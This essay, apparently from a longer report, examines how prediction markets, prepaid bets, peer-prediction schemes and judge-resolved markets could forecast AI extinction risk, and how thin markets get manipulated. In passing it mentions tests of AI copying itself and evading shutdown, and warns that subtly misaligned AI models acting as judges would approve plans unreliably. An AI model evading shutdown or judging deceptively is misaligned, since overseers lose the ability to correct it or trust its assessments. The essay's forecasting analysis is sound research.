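Suppose a trader is certain that AI will kill everyone by 2040, and a contract that pays $1 if this happens costs 5 cents. The trader has no reason to buy it at any price above zero, because nobody will be there to pay or receive the dollar if the trader is right, and the money is lost if the trader is wrong.

The opposite contract, a bet against extinction, is no more informative. It pays $1 in every future in which someone is alive to collect it. A trader who puts the risk at 90% and one who puts it at one in a million would both see it as a sort of savings bond, although the first may prefer to spend the money now. Its price depends on interest rates and on how much people trust the exchange, so a market could show a 4% chance of extinction whether the true risk was negligible or overwhelming.

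Lesser catastrophes distort the price less. Let w be the value of a dollar after the catastrophe, compared with a dollar if it doesn't happen. Ignoring interest, a trader who gives the catastrophe a probability of p breaks even at

m = pw / (pw + 1 − p).

Suppose a trader puts the probability of a disaster, p, at 20%. If a dollar is worth as much to the trader after the disaster as it would be without one, w is 1 and the price is 20%. If w is a quarter, because banks have failed or the exchange may not survive, the price drops to 6%. In the case of extinction, w is zero, so the price is zero whatever p is. The price can also be too high. If a disaster left people poor but the exchange still paid, a dollar might be worth twice as much to them, and the same trader would pay up to 33%.

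Play-money sites run extinction markets anyway. In September 2024, Manifold's page for *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* listed a related question on whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2030, which stood at 7%. Another question with almost the same wording stood at 12%, but Manifold was due to void it in 2027 and return traders' stakes regardless of what they had predicted.

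### Paying the pessimist first

*Betting on bad futures* describes the usual workaround for this problem. The optimist pays the pessimist at the start, and the pessimist can use the money in the meantime. If the world survives, the pessimist pays it back with interest and a penalty.

The best-known example is a bet between the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned of extinction from AI. Under the terms Caplan (2017) published, he paid Yudkowsky $100 at once. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. The world counts as ended only if no biological humans remain on the Earth's surface. Caplan would have accepted the same odds for an end of the world from any cause, since nobody would be left to repay him in any case.

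Doubling money in 13 years is a return of 5.5% a year above inflation, so Caplan saw the deal mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below that level. The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment how it differed from any other loan, since borrowers wouldn't repay a mortgage after the world ended either.

The comparison with a loan shows what can be inferred from the odds. If Yudkowsky could earn a real return of r elsewhere and gives extinction a probability of q, he gains on average when

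(1 − q) × $200 / (1 + r)^13 < $100.

In spring 2024, Vasco Grilo made a similar bet with Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, and Colbourn owes €20,000 plus inflation in January 2028 if he or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027 (Grilo 2024, *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*). The table gives the lowest probability of extinction at which each borrower comes out ahead.

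| Real return available elsewhere | Yudkowsky, 13 years | Colbourn, 3.7 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% |
| 10% | 0% | 29% |

The longer bet is almost useless as evidence of belief, because a modest change in the assumed return moves the break-even point from 35% to 6%. The shorter bet is better evidence. Colbourn's acceptance fits his remarks in the discussion that he thought the world had perhaps a 60% chance of being doomed and that he had an even chance of never having to repay.

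But both men had other motives. Yudkowsky said he had proposed the bet as a joke about Caplan's habit of winning, and it did not necessarily reflect a strong view. Colbourn said he mainly wanted to signal how seriously he takes the danger. He also thought that money for PauseAI in 2024 was worth far more than twice the sum in 2028, which would justify the deal even at a much lower probability of extinction. When a commenter objected that a personal loan would be cheaper, he replied that he had no stable income and could get only loans backed by cryptocurrency, at about 10% interest.

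The lender's side is equally hard to interpret because of the risk of default. *Doom loans* points out that the pessimist presumably plans to spend the money, so it may be gone when the debt is due. Grilo, who puts the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year, needed to expect at least 60% of the repayment for the bet to beat investing in shares, and expected 90%. Almost all of the missing 10% comes from doubt that Colbourn would pay, not doubt that humanity would survive. Collateral would remove the doubt about payment, but a pessimist who must lock up €20,000 to receive €10,000 has less to spend than before, which defeats the purpose of the bet. A house might work as collateral because its owner could keep living in it, but Colbourn had heard that such a contract might not be enforceable.

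In 2026 Colbourn accepted a second bet, with Caplan, for $250 against $500 plus inflation on 1 January 2030. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, adds that people who took their pessimism seriously would be borrowing massively, and that he has never met one who claimed to be. This argument has some force against anyone who expects the end within a few years, but very little against the median member of the concerned camp, who puts the risk at 20% by 2100. Even if all of that risk fell within the next 13 years, it would justify paying only about 1.8 percentage points more interest a year than someone who saw no risk would pay, and lenders usually charge individuals a larger markup.

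Prepaid bets can take a conditional form. A commenter on Caplan's 2017 post had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, in return for $1,000 plus inflation if someone builds a superintelligent AI outside human control and the world survives. The $10 is not refunded if nobody builds such a system, so the odds reflect both whether someone will build one and whether the world would survive it. Two people could bet on the second question alone by agreeing on terms now and transferring money only once the system exists. They would also keep the use of their savings until then, but each would have to trust the other to pay.

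### Chains of yearly markets

Forecasters have also proposed replacing one long-running market with a series of one-year markets. Each would pay according to the price of the next, and only the last would pay according to the event itself. Traders' money would be tied up for only a year at a time, and anyone who expected opinion to move toward their own view could profit without waiting for the final payout.

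The objection is that a chain's prices can be consistent and wrong. Suppose the right price is 30%, but every market in a five-year chain is priced at 5%. Someone who buys this year's contract for 5 cents will receive next year's price, which is also 5 cents. To profit from the error, the trader must either persuade others within the year that the price is too low or keep buying each year's contract until the last market pays, which ties up money for as long as a single five-year contract would. Traders in an ordinary long-term market can already sell after a year at the market price, so the chain adds little.

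A chain of markets, in which traders in each market predict the next one's price, doesn't work for extinction. The final market can't reward anyone who correctly predicted extinction, so its price carries no information about the risk. Traders in the market before it are then predicting an uninformative price, and the same problem affects every earlier market. Some schemes pay forecasters without ever observing the outcome, but they need other safeguards against uninformative forecasts.

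### Betting on a smaller disaster

The remaining option is to bet on something else that people will survive. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* uses the world economy as the substitute.

Karnofsky expects AI to change the economy dramatically but is undecided whether the change will be good or bad, while Caplan expects nothing dramatic soon. Karnofsky wins $5,000 in their bet if the economy goes through an extreme change by the end of 2044, for example if world output reaches at least four times a baseline level in some year. Both should be around to settle the bet in most of the futures it covers. But Karnofsky can win through enormous prosperity as well as through collapse, so the result may show who was right about AI's power but not about its danger.

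A market on whether AI will cause a disaster that kills a million people would still measure a direct danger, but it would miss any catastrophe that came without a smaller one first. Suppose a concerned trader puts the risk of extinction at 20% and thinks three quarters of that risk comes from an AI system taking over suddenly, with no earlier disaster. A market on the smaller disaster would reflect only the other 5 percentage points. Its price might also rise for reasons that have little to do with extinction, such as criminals using AI to make weapons.

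The camps also disagree about what a smaller event would mean. Blake and Yael, the pair from the 2023 adversarial collaboration, would still be 30 points apart if testers found that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown. A substitute event, such as a developer losing control of an AI system for a month, is therefore most useful when it is close to the disputed step. But events closer to extinction are rarer, and traders can count less on being paid.

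### What would have happened otherwise

An unmet condition is a smaller problem than it may seem. Suppose traders bet on how many serious AI accidents will happen if governments sign a treaty by 2030. If governments don't sign one in time, the organizer voids the market and can open another with a deadline of 2035. If they sign by then, the number of accidents that follow will settle the bets.

No later event can settle a question about a past that did not happen, such as whether there would have been fewer accidents by now if governments had signed a treaty in 2023. In the formula for the expected gain, c is zero, so a trader gains nothing at any price, and no interest payment or early deadline changes that. Evidence can still make one answer more plausible. For instance, if some countries had signed and others had not, researchers could compare them. But a market could pay only on what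 the researchers conclude.

Skeptics and people concerned about AI risk are likely to end up disputing a question that pays out too late or never. If 2040 arrives without a catastrophe, skeptics can say that the danger was never real, and concerned people can say that safeguards prevented it. Bets made beforehand on the accident rate both with and without the safeguards could narrow that argument, but only the bets on the course that governments and companies actually took would pay out.

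## Paying forecasters when the outcome cannot be observed

An organizer who will never see an outcome, or can't wait for it, can pay forecasters based on how their answers compare with other people's. A market could then pay for forecasts of accidents both with and without a treaty, because neither payment would depend on what governments do. A market on extinction could pay within weeks, which matters because no one could collect after an extinction. However, people can agree with each other and still be wrong.

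The crudest way to pay forecasters without observing the outcome is to pay two people when their answers match. This elicits only information that each knows the other has, because anyone with unusual evidence loses money by using it. In peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published in 2005, the organizer uses each person's report to predict what a randomly chosen peer will report, and pays more when the prediction is better. A well-known weakness of this method, summarized in *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), is that honest reporting is only one of many equilibria, and people who all give the same uninformative answer can earn at least as much as they would by reporting honestly.

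### Scoring each trader against the last one

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, turn this idea into a market. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and then reports a new one. After every report, the organizer draws lots and closes the market with a small fixed probability. The last few traders get a flat fee. Everyone else's payment depends on the forecast they found (q₀), the forecast they left (q) and the last forecast of all (r):

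payment = r × ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))

A market can pay traders without observing the outcome by using the last forecast in its place in the usual logarithmic scoring rule. A trader who moves the forecast from 10% to 15% earns 0.026 if the last forecast is 18% and loses 0.034 if it is 5%. To score about 40 traders and pay 10 others a flat fee, an organizer would give the market a 1 in 50 chance of closing after each report, so that it collects 50 reports on average. Traders could also buy and sell shares that pay the last forecast in cents, so a share would pay 18 cents if the last forecast were 18%.

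The formula rewards traders for predicting the last forecast, but the organizer wants to know how likely they think the event is. Both call for the same answer if the last trader is honest and knows everything the earlier traders knew, and more. A trader who puts the risk at 20% should expect a better-informed person's estimate to be 20% on average, for the same reason that forecasters can't expect their own estimates to rise or fall on average. The trader's best prediction of the last forecast is therefore 20%, which is also their honest estimate of the risk.

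The flat fee prevents a particular lie. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the forecast starts at 50%, and the first trader's private evidence, which could have pointed to either 49% or 99%, points to 49%. If the next trader is the last and knows almost nothing, the first trader can claim 99%, be believed, and earn about 0.64 more than by telling the truth, because the formula pays more for confident agreement than hesitant agreement. With enough traders in between, each adding their own evidence, the lie has little influence on the last forecast. This takes more traders when each one's evidence is weaker.

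Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that no trader gains by lying if the others are honest. The proof assumes that traders are rational, care only about their average winnings, and know this about each other. It also requires that different evidence lead to different forecasts, so that later traders can infer the evidence from the forecast, and that each trader's evidence be informative but not overwhelming.

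The two remaining assumptions are the hardest to meet in the AI dispute. One is that traders' evidence is independent given the outcome, as when two laboratories run separate tests. The other is that traders share a common prior, meaning that they would all have given the same probability before seeing any evidence, and they all know this.

The scheme discourages empty answers but does not rule them out. If every trader repeats the same number, nobody improves on the previous forecast, so everyone after the first scored trader earns nothing from the formula. The evidence for the design is theoretical, and Srinivasan and colleagues call experiments the most important next step. They describe tests of earlier schemes as few, with mixed results.

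### When should two people agree?

The common prior comes from an older argument about disagreement. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people start from the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two people have seen different evidence. Common knowledge means that each person knows both probabilities, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

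Aumann's example is a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at the start. Two people each toss it once in private. The one who sees heads gives the next toss a two-thirds chance of heads, and the one who sees tails gives it one third. When they share these estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both revise to one half. If each had tossed the coin several times without knowing how many times the other had, they might have to exchange revised estimates more than once before they agreed.

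The economist John Harsanyi had argued that rational people who have always received the same information have no basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann acknowledged that people who respect each other still disagree, which could count against this view, but they may suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning. He also wrote that reconciling probabilities makes sense as an indirect exchange of information, but not if the differences in priors are "innate".

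*People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (Lederman, 2015) shows that Aumann's agreement theorem needs more assumptions than its usual summary suggests. For example, people must commonly know that they share a particular prior and that each of them updates it in the standard way. Two researchers could start with the same prior and still disagree forever because neither is sure that the other started with it.

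The camps still disagreed after eight weeks of argument in 2023, so at least one of the theorem's conditions must have failed. The result does not show which one; the participants may have had different priors, or they may have distrusted each other's reasoning.

### Two camps and one last trader

Suppose first that the camps differ only in evidence. Everyone starts at 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. The concerned camp has seen evidence that multiplies the odds by about 12, raising its forecast to its 2023 median of 20%. The skeptics have seen different evidence that divides the odds by 17, lowering theirs to 0.12%. If a concerned trader reports 20%, a skeptic can infer the evidence behind it, combine it with their own, and report about 1.4%. Later traders with nothing to add would leave the forecast there. The market would then have pooled the evidence, whereas averaging the two estimates would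 give about 10%.

The answer depends on the traders' evidence being independent. If two concerned traders have read the same essay and the other traders treat their reports as separate evidence, the odds rise by a factor of 12 twice, and the second rise takes the forecast from 20% to 75%. This error would be easy to make because people who follow the AI debate read many of the same papers.

Suppose that everyone has seen the same evidence and the camps differ only in their priors, so nobody learns anything from the reports. To make the last forecast as trustworthy as possible, the organizer puts trusted people in the final places, another option that Srinivasan and colleagues mention. These people report honestly, but each belongs to one camp or the other. An earlier trader earns the most by reporting the average of 20% and 0.12%, weighted by the chance that the last trader comes from each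 camp. The table shows this average and how much a trader from each camp would expect to lose by giving an honest forecast instead.

| Chance that the last trader is concerned | Most profitable report | Cost of honesty, concerned trader | Cost of honesty, skeptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 10.1% | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| 90% | 18.0% | 0.001 | 0.74 |

Both camps should give the same report in each row, so the forecasts would seem to converge even though nobody had changed their mind. The shared forecast would depend on whom the organizer invited. The price in an ordinary market also depends on who takes part, but traders who are wrong eventually lose money to those who are right. Here, forecasters lose money only if they misjudge who was invited.

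Without trusted people at the end, traders have even less reason to forecast honestly. The market stops at random, so the last trader doesn't know that they are last and has the same reason as everyone else to guess what others will say. If all traders expect the others to report 5%, then 5% is the most profitable report for each of them, and the same is true of 15%. In *Carroll Mechanisms*, a research plan for markets that reward people for revealing their reasoning, Brown and McCormick (2026) conclude that self-resolving markets need a common prior to be truthful, but leave open whether such markets could be useful anyway.

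*Collective intelligence in science* (2026) proposes a play-money market with the same weakness. A random draw decides whether a hypothesis counts as true, and the probability that it does equals the market's final price. If that price is 30%, a share is worth 30 cents on average whether or not the hypothesis is true. The paper argues that participants could settle into the habit of sharing their evidence by chat and trading as if the truth decided the result. That could happen if they all expected it of each other, but the payments do not favor that habit over any other.

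An organizer could run one self-resolving market for each camp. A common prior is more plausible within a camp, so each market might pool its members' evidence fairly well. The two resulting forecasts would be better informed, and the gap between them would more cleanly measure how far the camps' priors differ.

### Predicting the other team

Reciprocal scoring is a simpler method in which the organizer divides forecasters with good records into two separate teams and pays each person according to how close their forecast comes to the other team's median. Karger, Monrad and colleagues intended it for forecasts of policy effects and distant events (*Reciprocal Scoring*, 2021). As in a survey, the organizer can ask forecasters to assume that a policy takes effect immediately, with everything else unchanged.

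The risk that forecasters will agree on an uninformed answer is greater here than in the self-resolving market. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who must forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all do serious research and say 500 million, all do a quick search and say 100 million, or all say zero. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If everyone knows that one of the three always does the research, and that research leads everyone to the same figure, only 500 million remains stable. This example, too, depends on a common prior. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* makes a similar point informally, arguing that people will settle on the most accurate answer if they all expect the others to aim for accuracy.

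Private evidence is another problem, because an employee who has seen an alarming test result at an AI company should ignore it to score well if the other team can't know about it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact independently, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. Large teams can therefore help find an obscure article, but not a company secret. In a self-resolving market, the employee's report would at least influence later traders.

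In the first experiment, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of June 2021, including oil prices, the weather and COVID-19 cases. The researchers offered one group prizes for accuracy, offered a second group prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and offered a third group prizes by lottery. The scores below measure error relative to the lottery group, so lower scores are better.

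| Basis of the prize | Median score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 |
| Matching the superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Lottery | −0.34 |

The first two groups did not differ significantly, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of each forecast, the group with prizes for accuracy did slightly better than the group that had to match the panel (p = .03). But the superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes. The experiment therefore shows that people work hard to match a panel that has an incentive to be accurate, but not what happens when nobody's pay depends on the real outcome, as with forecasts of extinction by 2100.

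The second study had no such anchor. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams did not communicate, yet their rankings of the policies by lives saved had a correlation of 0.83. Later research supported parts of the ranking, such as the small effect of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave weaker support to the forecasters' favorite single measure, a three-week stay-at-home order.

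The teams agreed with one another, but their forecasts were too low. Their combined median forecast for deaths in 2021 was about 110,000, and nearly 317,000 people had died by late September of that year. In an anonymous survey afterward, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their exact beliefs, by an average of only 15%.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes the method as a supplement to ordinary scoring for questions about existential risk. In the dispute between the camps, the result would depend on how the organizer formed the teams. Two teams of skeptics would probably agree on a figure near 0.12%, and two concerned teams on one near 20%, so all four would score well. If one team came from each camp and each expected the other to answer honestly, both would earn the most by reporting the other camp's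 number. The exercise could then show how well the camps understand each other without giving a good estimate of the risk.

### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, pays people for honest opinions instead of matching ones. Respondents answer a multiple-choice question and also predict how others will answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

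score for an answer = ln(actual share / predicted share)

Suppose the question is whether AI will probably cause a catastrophe this century. Everyone predicts that 10% will say yes, but 20% do. Respondents who say yes each score ln(0.20/0.10) = 0.69, and those who say no each score ln(0.80/0.90) = −0.12. Respondents also earn points for predicting the shares accurately.

The rule favors honesty because people who share a prior should treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes in the danger will expect more "yes" answers than a nonbeliever would, and so expects "yes" to be more common than the group predicts. People with different priors may reason otherwise. For example, a safety researcher who thinks everyone underestimates the number of skeptics would expect to earn more by answering as a skeptic. Respondents can also coordinate on an uninformative answer.

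Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested the method mainly by asking people what they recognized, because an experimenter can detect lies on such questions by including things that do not exist. Karger and colleagues also cite a 2017 study by Frank and others in which the method made answers to online surveys more honest. These results concern whether people report what they think. The concerned and skeptical camps probably do so already, at least in surveys that ask for their probabilities, and their dispute remains when the first honestly reports 20% and the second 0.12%.

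### Letting judges decide

Organizers can instead ask someone to examine the evidence afterward and declare a result, which is already common practice. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prediction markets on blockchains, describes markets in which a single arbiter, a network of reporters or a vote decides the result, and notes that AI agents can gather the evidence.

Peter McCluskey drafted a set of such markets in 2025 about corrigible AI, meaning AI that accepts correction and shutdown from the people in charge of it. The first is about whether the company that builds the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broadly human-level abilities, will put corrigibility above any other goal. The second is about whether experts will agree, a year after AGI arrives, on how to increase AI's abilities safely. The third is about the same question as the second, but McCluskey would void it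 if the company did not put corrigibility first. All three rely on a Metaculus question to determine when AGI has arrived, and he would void them if it had not arrived by 2050.

Only the second market needs judges. McCluskey plans to ask three leading AI models whether at least 90% of leading AI developers have agreed on a clear plan for safe development. The plan must be about as specific as the Manhattan Project was a year before Hiroshima, and two thirds of well-informed people must think its benefits substantially outweigh its risks. McCluskey would check the models' answers against discussions among human experts and expect other prediction markets to show a falling risk of catastrophe. By October 2025, about ten people had traded play money in Manifold's *Will AGI create a consensus among experts*, and the price was 35%.

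The judges allow bets on a vague but important question to be settled within a year of AGI. The instruction to read the question as people would have understood it in March 2025 also limits later changes in meaning. But traders have to predict the judges' verdict, which may differ from the truth. Developers could agree on a plan that doesn't work. The models acting as judges may come from companies whose plans they are assessing, and if those models were subtly misaligned, their approval would be least reliable in the cases that matter most. Using other markets as a check is also circular if traders there are watching this one.

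Unreliable judges can make the camps look closer than they are. Suppose skeptics give a plan a 90% chance of being safe and concerned traders give it 30%. Both expect the judges to approve 90% of safe plans and 40% of unsafe ones. For a contract that pays $1 if the judges approve the plan, the skeptics would then pay up to 85 cents and the concerned traders up to 55 cents. The gap shrinks from 60 points to 30 even though neither side has changed its view of the plan's safety. The third market also has the same confounding problem as any conditional market, since a company that prioritizes corrigibility may be more careful in other ways.

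Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, give the judge a smaller job. Traders submit evidence as well as forecasts, and the market closes once it has collected a set number of items. In the main example, traders forecast which of two AI models is better at a task, and each item is a test question with its answer. An AI judge checks the items, and anyone who disagrees can stake money on a dispute. The organizer then draws the winner by lot, with odds that favor the model that passed more tests. At one possible setting, a model that passed 60% of the tests would have an 88% chance of beating a rival that passed 40%. The lottery limits the effect of any one item. With 1,000 tests, withholding one could change that chance by only about 0.2 percentage points.

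Peer prediction could be used to check the evidence, but its guarantees do not carry over when the same people both trade and verify. A trader who owns shares in one model has a reason to reject tests that the model fails.

An evidence market could suit a narrow safety question, such as which of two safeguards stops more attempts to misuse a model. It requires agreement on which answer each piece of evidence supports. That agreement is missing on the larger question of AI risk, as the concerned group's split in 2023 over the replication and shutdown test showed.

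## Thin trading and manipulation

Even a question with a clear answer needs people to bet on it, and conditional questions about AI attract few traders. About ten people had traded in Peter McCluskey's market on expert consensus by October 2025. In a market that small, someone who wants to buy may find nobody willing to sell, and one bet can set the price that everyone else sees. An automated market maker always offers to trade, so buyers don't have to wait for a seller. The more money it has, the less a single bet can move the price.

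### What a subsidy buys

A market maker that uses Hanson's logarithmic rule sets its price by counting the contracts it has sold. If it has sold Y contracts that pay $1 on "yes" and N that pay $1 on "no", the price of the next "yes" contract is

price = e^(Y/b) / (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b)).

The organizer chooses b, an amount of money that determines how far a trade moves the price. Suppose the market opens at 50 cents. With b at $100, someone who buys 20 "yes" contracts pays $10.50 and moves the price to 55 cents. With b at $1,000, the same move takes 200 contracts and $105.

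The organizer can lose at most b × ln n, where n is the number of possible outcomes. For a yes-or-no question with b at $100, the limit is $69, the same as under the logarithmic scoring rule. The loss is in effect a subsidy to the traders who improved the forecast.

Suppose a foundation has $10,000 to find out how various events would change the probability of an AI disaster. Each event needs a pair of markets, one that applies if the event happens and one that applies if it doesn't. The organizer will void one market in each pair, so the same money can back both. The table shows what someone would have to pay to raise a price to 15% after earlier traders have brought it down to 5%.

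| Events covered | Subsidy per pair | b | Cost of moving one price from 5% to 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $14,427 | $1,605 |
| 10 | $1,000 | $1,443 | $160 |
| 100 | $100 | $144 | $16 |
| 1,000 | $10 | $14 | $1.60 |

The 2023 adversarial collaboration began with about 250 possible cruxes. If the foundation opened markets on all of them, anyone could spend $6.42 to triple the apparent risk in one market.

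The foundation could instead run a single market on every combination of answers. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 combinations, and b × ln 1,024 is ten times b × ln 2, so the combined market costs no more than ten separate ones. It also gives the probability of each answer conditional on any of the others. But the subsidy per question is no larger than before, so each price is just as cheap to move. The number of combinations also doubles with every added question, which makes the prices hard to calculate. Fifty questions have more than a quadrillion combinations.

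### A random shock in 817 markets

In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) report the largest test of whether such moves last. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 Manifold markets to three groups. They bought "yes" in one group until the price had risen by 5 percentage points, bought "no" in another until it had fallen by 5, and left the third alone. Many of the questions were about AI.

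Manifold's automated market maker uses a different formula from Hanson's. It keeps a stock of "yes" and "no" contracts. When a trader pays 100 units of play money to buy "yes", the market maker converts them into 100 contracts of each kind, adds these to its stock, and gives the trader "yes" contracts until the product of the two stocks returns to its original value. If the market maker starts with 1,000 of each, the trader receives 191 contracts and the price rises from 50% to 54.8%.

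These markets were small, averaging 27 traders and about $19 in total volume each, at the rate Manifold then used to convert winnings into charitable donations. The sample excluded markets with fewer than ten traders and the best-funded markets, where moving the price by five points would have cost more than $2.

| Time since the bets | Gap between "yes" and "no" groups |
|---|---|
| At once | 10 points |
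| 1 week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

The bets contained no information, so the remaining price gap was error. After two months, a bet of $2 or less still left the average price almost three points off.

Rasooly and Rozzi had expected prices to recover only partly. In their model, traders disagree about the right price, dislike risk and have limited money, so each trades against the shock only up to a point. In a simulated market with 11 such traders, prices reversed only about 40% of the shock. Prices recover even less if traders treat the price as evidence and move their own beliefs toward it, and not at all if traders adopt the price entirely.

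Some kinds of market recovered better than others in the first week.

| Feature | Recovery with it | Recovery without it | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the previous day | 51% | 19% | 0.04 |
| Same question on Metaculus | 47% | 23% | 0.10 |
| Above-median number of traders | 33% | 17% | 0.06 |
| Above-median total volume | 31% | 19% | 0.19 |

Only the first difference is statistically significant at the 5% level, and these features were not randomly assigned, so something else may have protected the price. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, prices recovered only 37% of the shock within a week.

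The effect also appeared in markets with real money. From December 2024 to February 2025, the same researchers moved prices by four points in 110 Manifold markets where traders could exchange the currency for dollars, spending an average of $15.72 per market. The gap between the two groups shrank faster than in the main experiment but was visible on each of the six days with complete data. These markets were also busier than the earlier ones, which may explain the faster recovery.

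The results contradict an older consensus that traders quickly undo any manipulation. In an experiment that the economist Colin Camerer published in 1998, the effect of large racetrack bets disappeared within about 20 minutes. But Camerer cancelled the bets after about 12 minutes. Regular bettors may also broadly agree on what a horse's odds should be, while people who trade on the consequences of an AI treaty have no such shared standard.

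Markets on conditional questions about AI risk probably resemble those that recovered poorly, since they tend to have few traders and may go days without a trade. They also resolve late. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded questions that would resolve after 2025 because such markets are less typical of other platforms, but acknowledged that very long-running markets may be relatively easy to manipulate. The experiment provides less evidence about prices near zero, where much of the dispute over AI risk lies, because the limit on cost removed many markets with extreme prices. The Metaculus comparison suggests that an organizer could inexpensively defend against manipulation by publishing a survey forecast of the same conditional probability beside the market, so that traders have something other than the price to go by.

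### When manipulators help

Hanson has long argued that manipulators can make a market more accurate, because a trader who pushes a price away from its correct level gives better-informed traders a chance to profit. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a manipulator who wants the price to be near a target that the other traders don't know. Those traders can correct for the direction in which they expect the manipulator to push, so the expected direction doesn't affect the price. Greater uncertainty about the target can improve the price, because it raises the profit from being well informed and so gives more people a reason to study the question.

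Early laboratory work supported this view. In a 2006 experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter, some traders earned a bonus that grew with the median price. The other traders knew which way these traders would push the price and adjusted for it, and the manipulation failed. In a later experiment by Oprea and colleagues, observers watched the market and guessed the outcome, and manipulators earned money for each observer they misled. The observers were no less accurate than observers of markets without manipulators.

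But in both experiments, the manipulators paid for their own trading losses. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) removed that restraint in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*. Eight traders bet on whether an event would be "black" or "white", and each privately saw a clue that was right two times in three. If six of the eight clues pointed to black, the probability of black was 94%. Forecasters watched the trading and divided a sum of money between the two outcomes. In 16 of the 20 rounds, the market also included a manipulator who knew the true answer, had plenty of cash, and earned money only when the forecasters invested wrongly.

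These manipulators could stop the market from combining the clues, and they misled the forecasters. Porter, a co-author, had also helped run the reassuring 2006 experiment. The design deliberately favored the manipulators, and each version of the market ran in only one session, so the experiment shows that such an attack can succeed but not how often it would. Deck and colleagues also found that the manipulators mainly affected completed trades, while offers still waiting for a buyer or seller remained informative. This finding is little help where a program does most of the buying and selling, because there may be few such offers to read.

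A manipulator can do harm without moving the price. In an experiment reported in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021), participants acting as managers chose a policy after seeing market prices. They underused the information in the prices when manipulators were present, and they also chose worse policies when they wrongly suspected manipulation.

Hanson's argument therefore depends on some trader knowing more than the current price reflects, or being able to find out at reasonable cost. That trader also needs enough money to outlast the manipulator, and must expect to profit. A market on next month's election meets these conditions fairly easily. In a conditional market on AI risk, the expectation of profit is the hardest condition to meet, because a trader who corrects the price may only get their stake back.

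### Refunds for the manipulator

Suppose the risk of a serious AI accident is 4% if governments sign a treaty and 8% if they don't, and the prices in two conditional markets match those risks. The organizer has set the liquidity parameter b at $1,443. A developer who opposes the treaty spends $126 to push the price for the case where they sign from 4% to 12%, which makes the treaty appear to raise the risk.

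If governments sign anyway, the developer expects to lose $57. If the false price helps to persuade them not to sign, the organizer voids the market and returns the $126, so the manipulation costs nothing. A campaigner who wants the treaty can do the same in the market that estimates the risk without one. Pushing up that estimate makes governments more likely to sign, in which case the organizer voids that market, so each side does best to manipulate the market for the option it opposes.

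Another trader who moved the price back to 4% could expect to earn the $57 that the developer expects to lose, but only if governments sign. At a 10% chance of that, the expected profit is $5.70, before allowing for interest on the stake. That may be too little to give anyone a reason to correct the wrong price. The manipulators in the experiment by Deck and colleagues did not care about their trading losses, and a trader who expects a refund is in roughly the same position. That experiment is therefore a better guide to decision markets than the earlier ones, in which manipulators bore their losses.

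Lotteries offer some protection. If the organizer chooses partly by lot and divides each payment by the probability of the option drawn, a loss on an option with a 10% chance is multiplied by ten if that option is drawn. The developer then expects to lose $57 however unlikely the treaty is, and the trader who corrects the price expects to gain the same amount.

### Who would want to move a price?

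Politicians in the early twentieth century bet on themselves to look like winners, according to historical work that Rasooly and Rozzi cite. In 2003 the US government cancelled its planned Policy Analysis Market, which would have covered events in the Middle East. One objection was that terrorists could trade to mislead observers. The economist Joseph Stiglitz warned that manipulation was a particular danger in a market with few participants.

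Many groups have a stake in AI policy and could gain from distorting these prices. A developer might want a licensing law to look useless, and a campaign group might want the risk without the law to look frightening. An investor in chip companies could profit if a false price made export limits seem more likely. The $126 in the treaty example is tiny compared with the cost of a lobbying campaign. The reward for manipulation is also small at present, because few officials consult such markets. That reward would grow as the prices gained influence, so a market that has not been manipulated so far may be manipulated once people rely on it.

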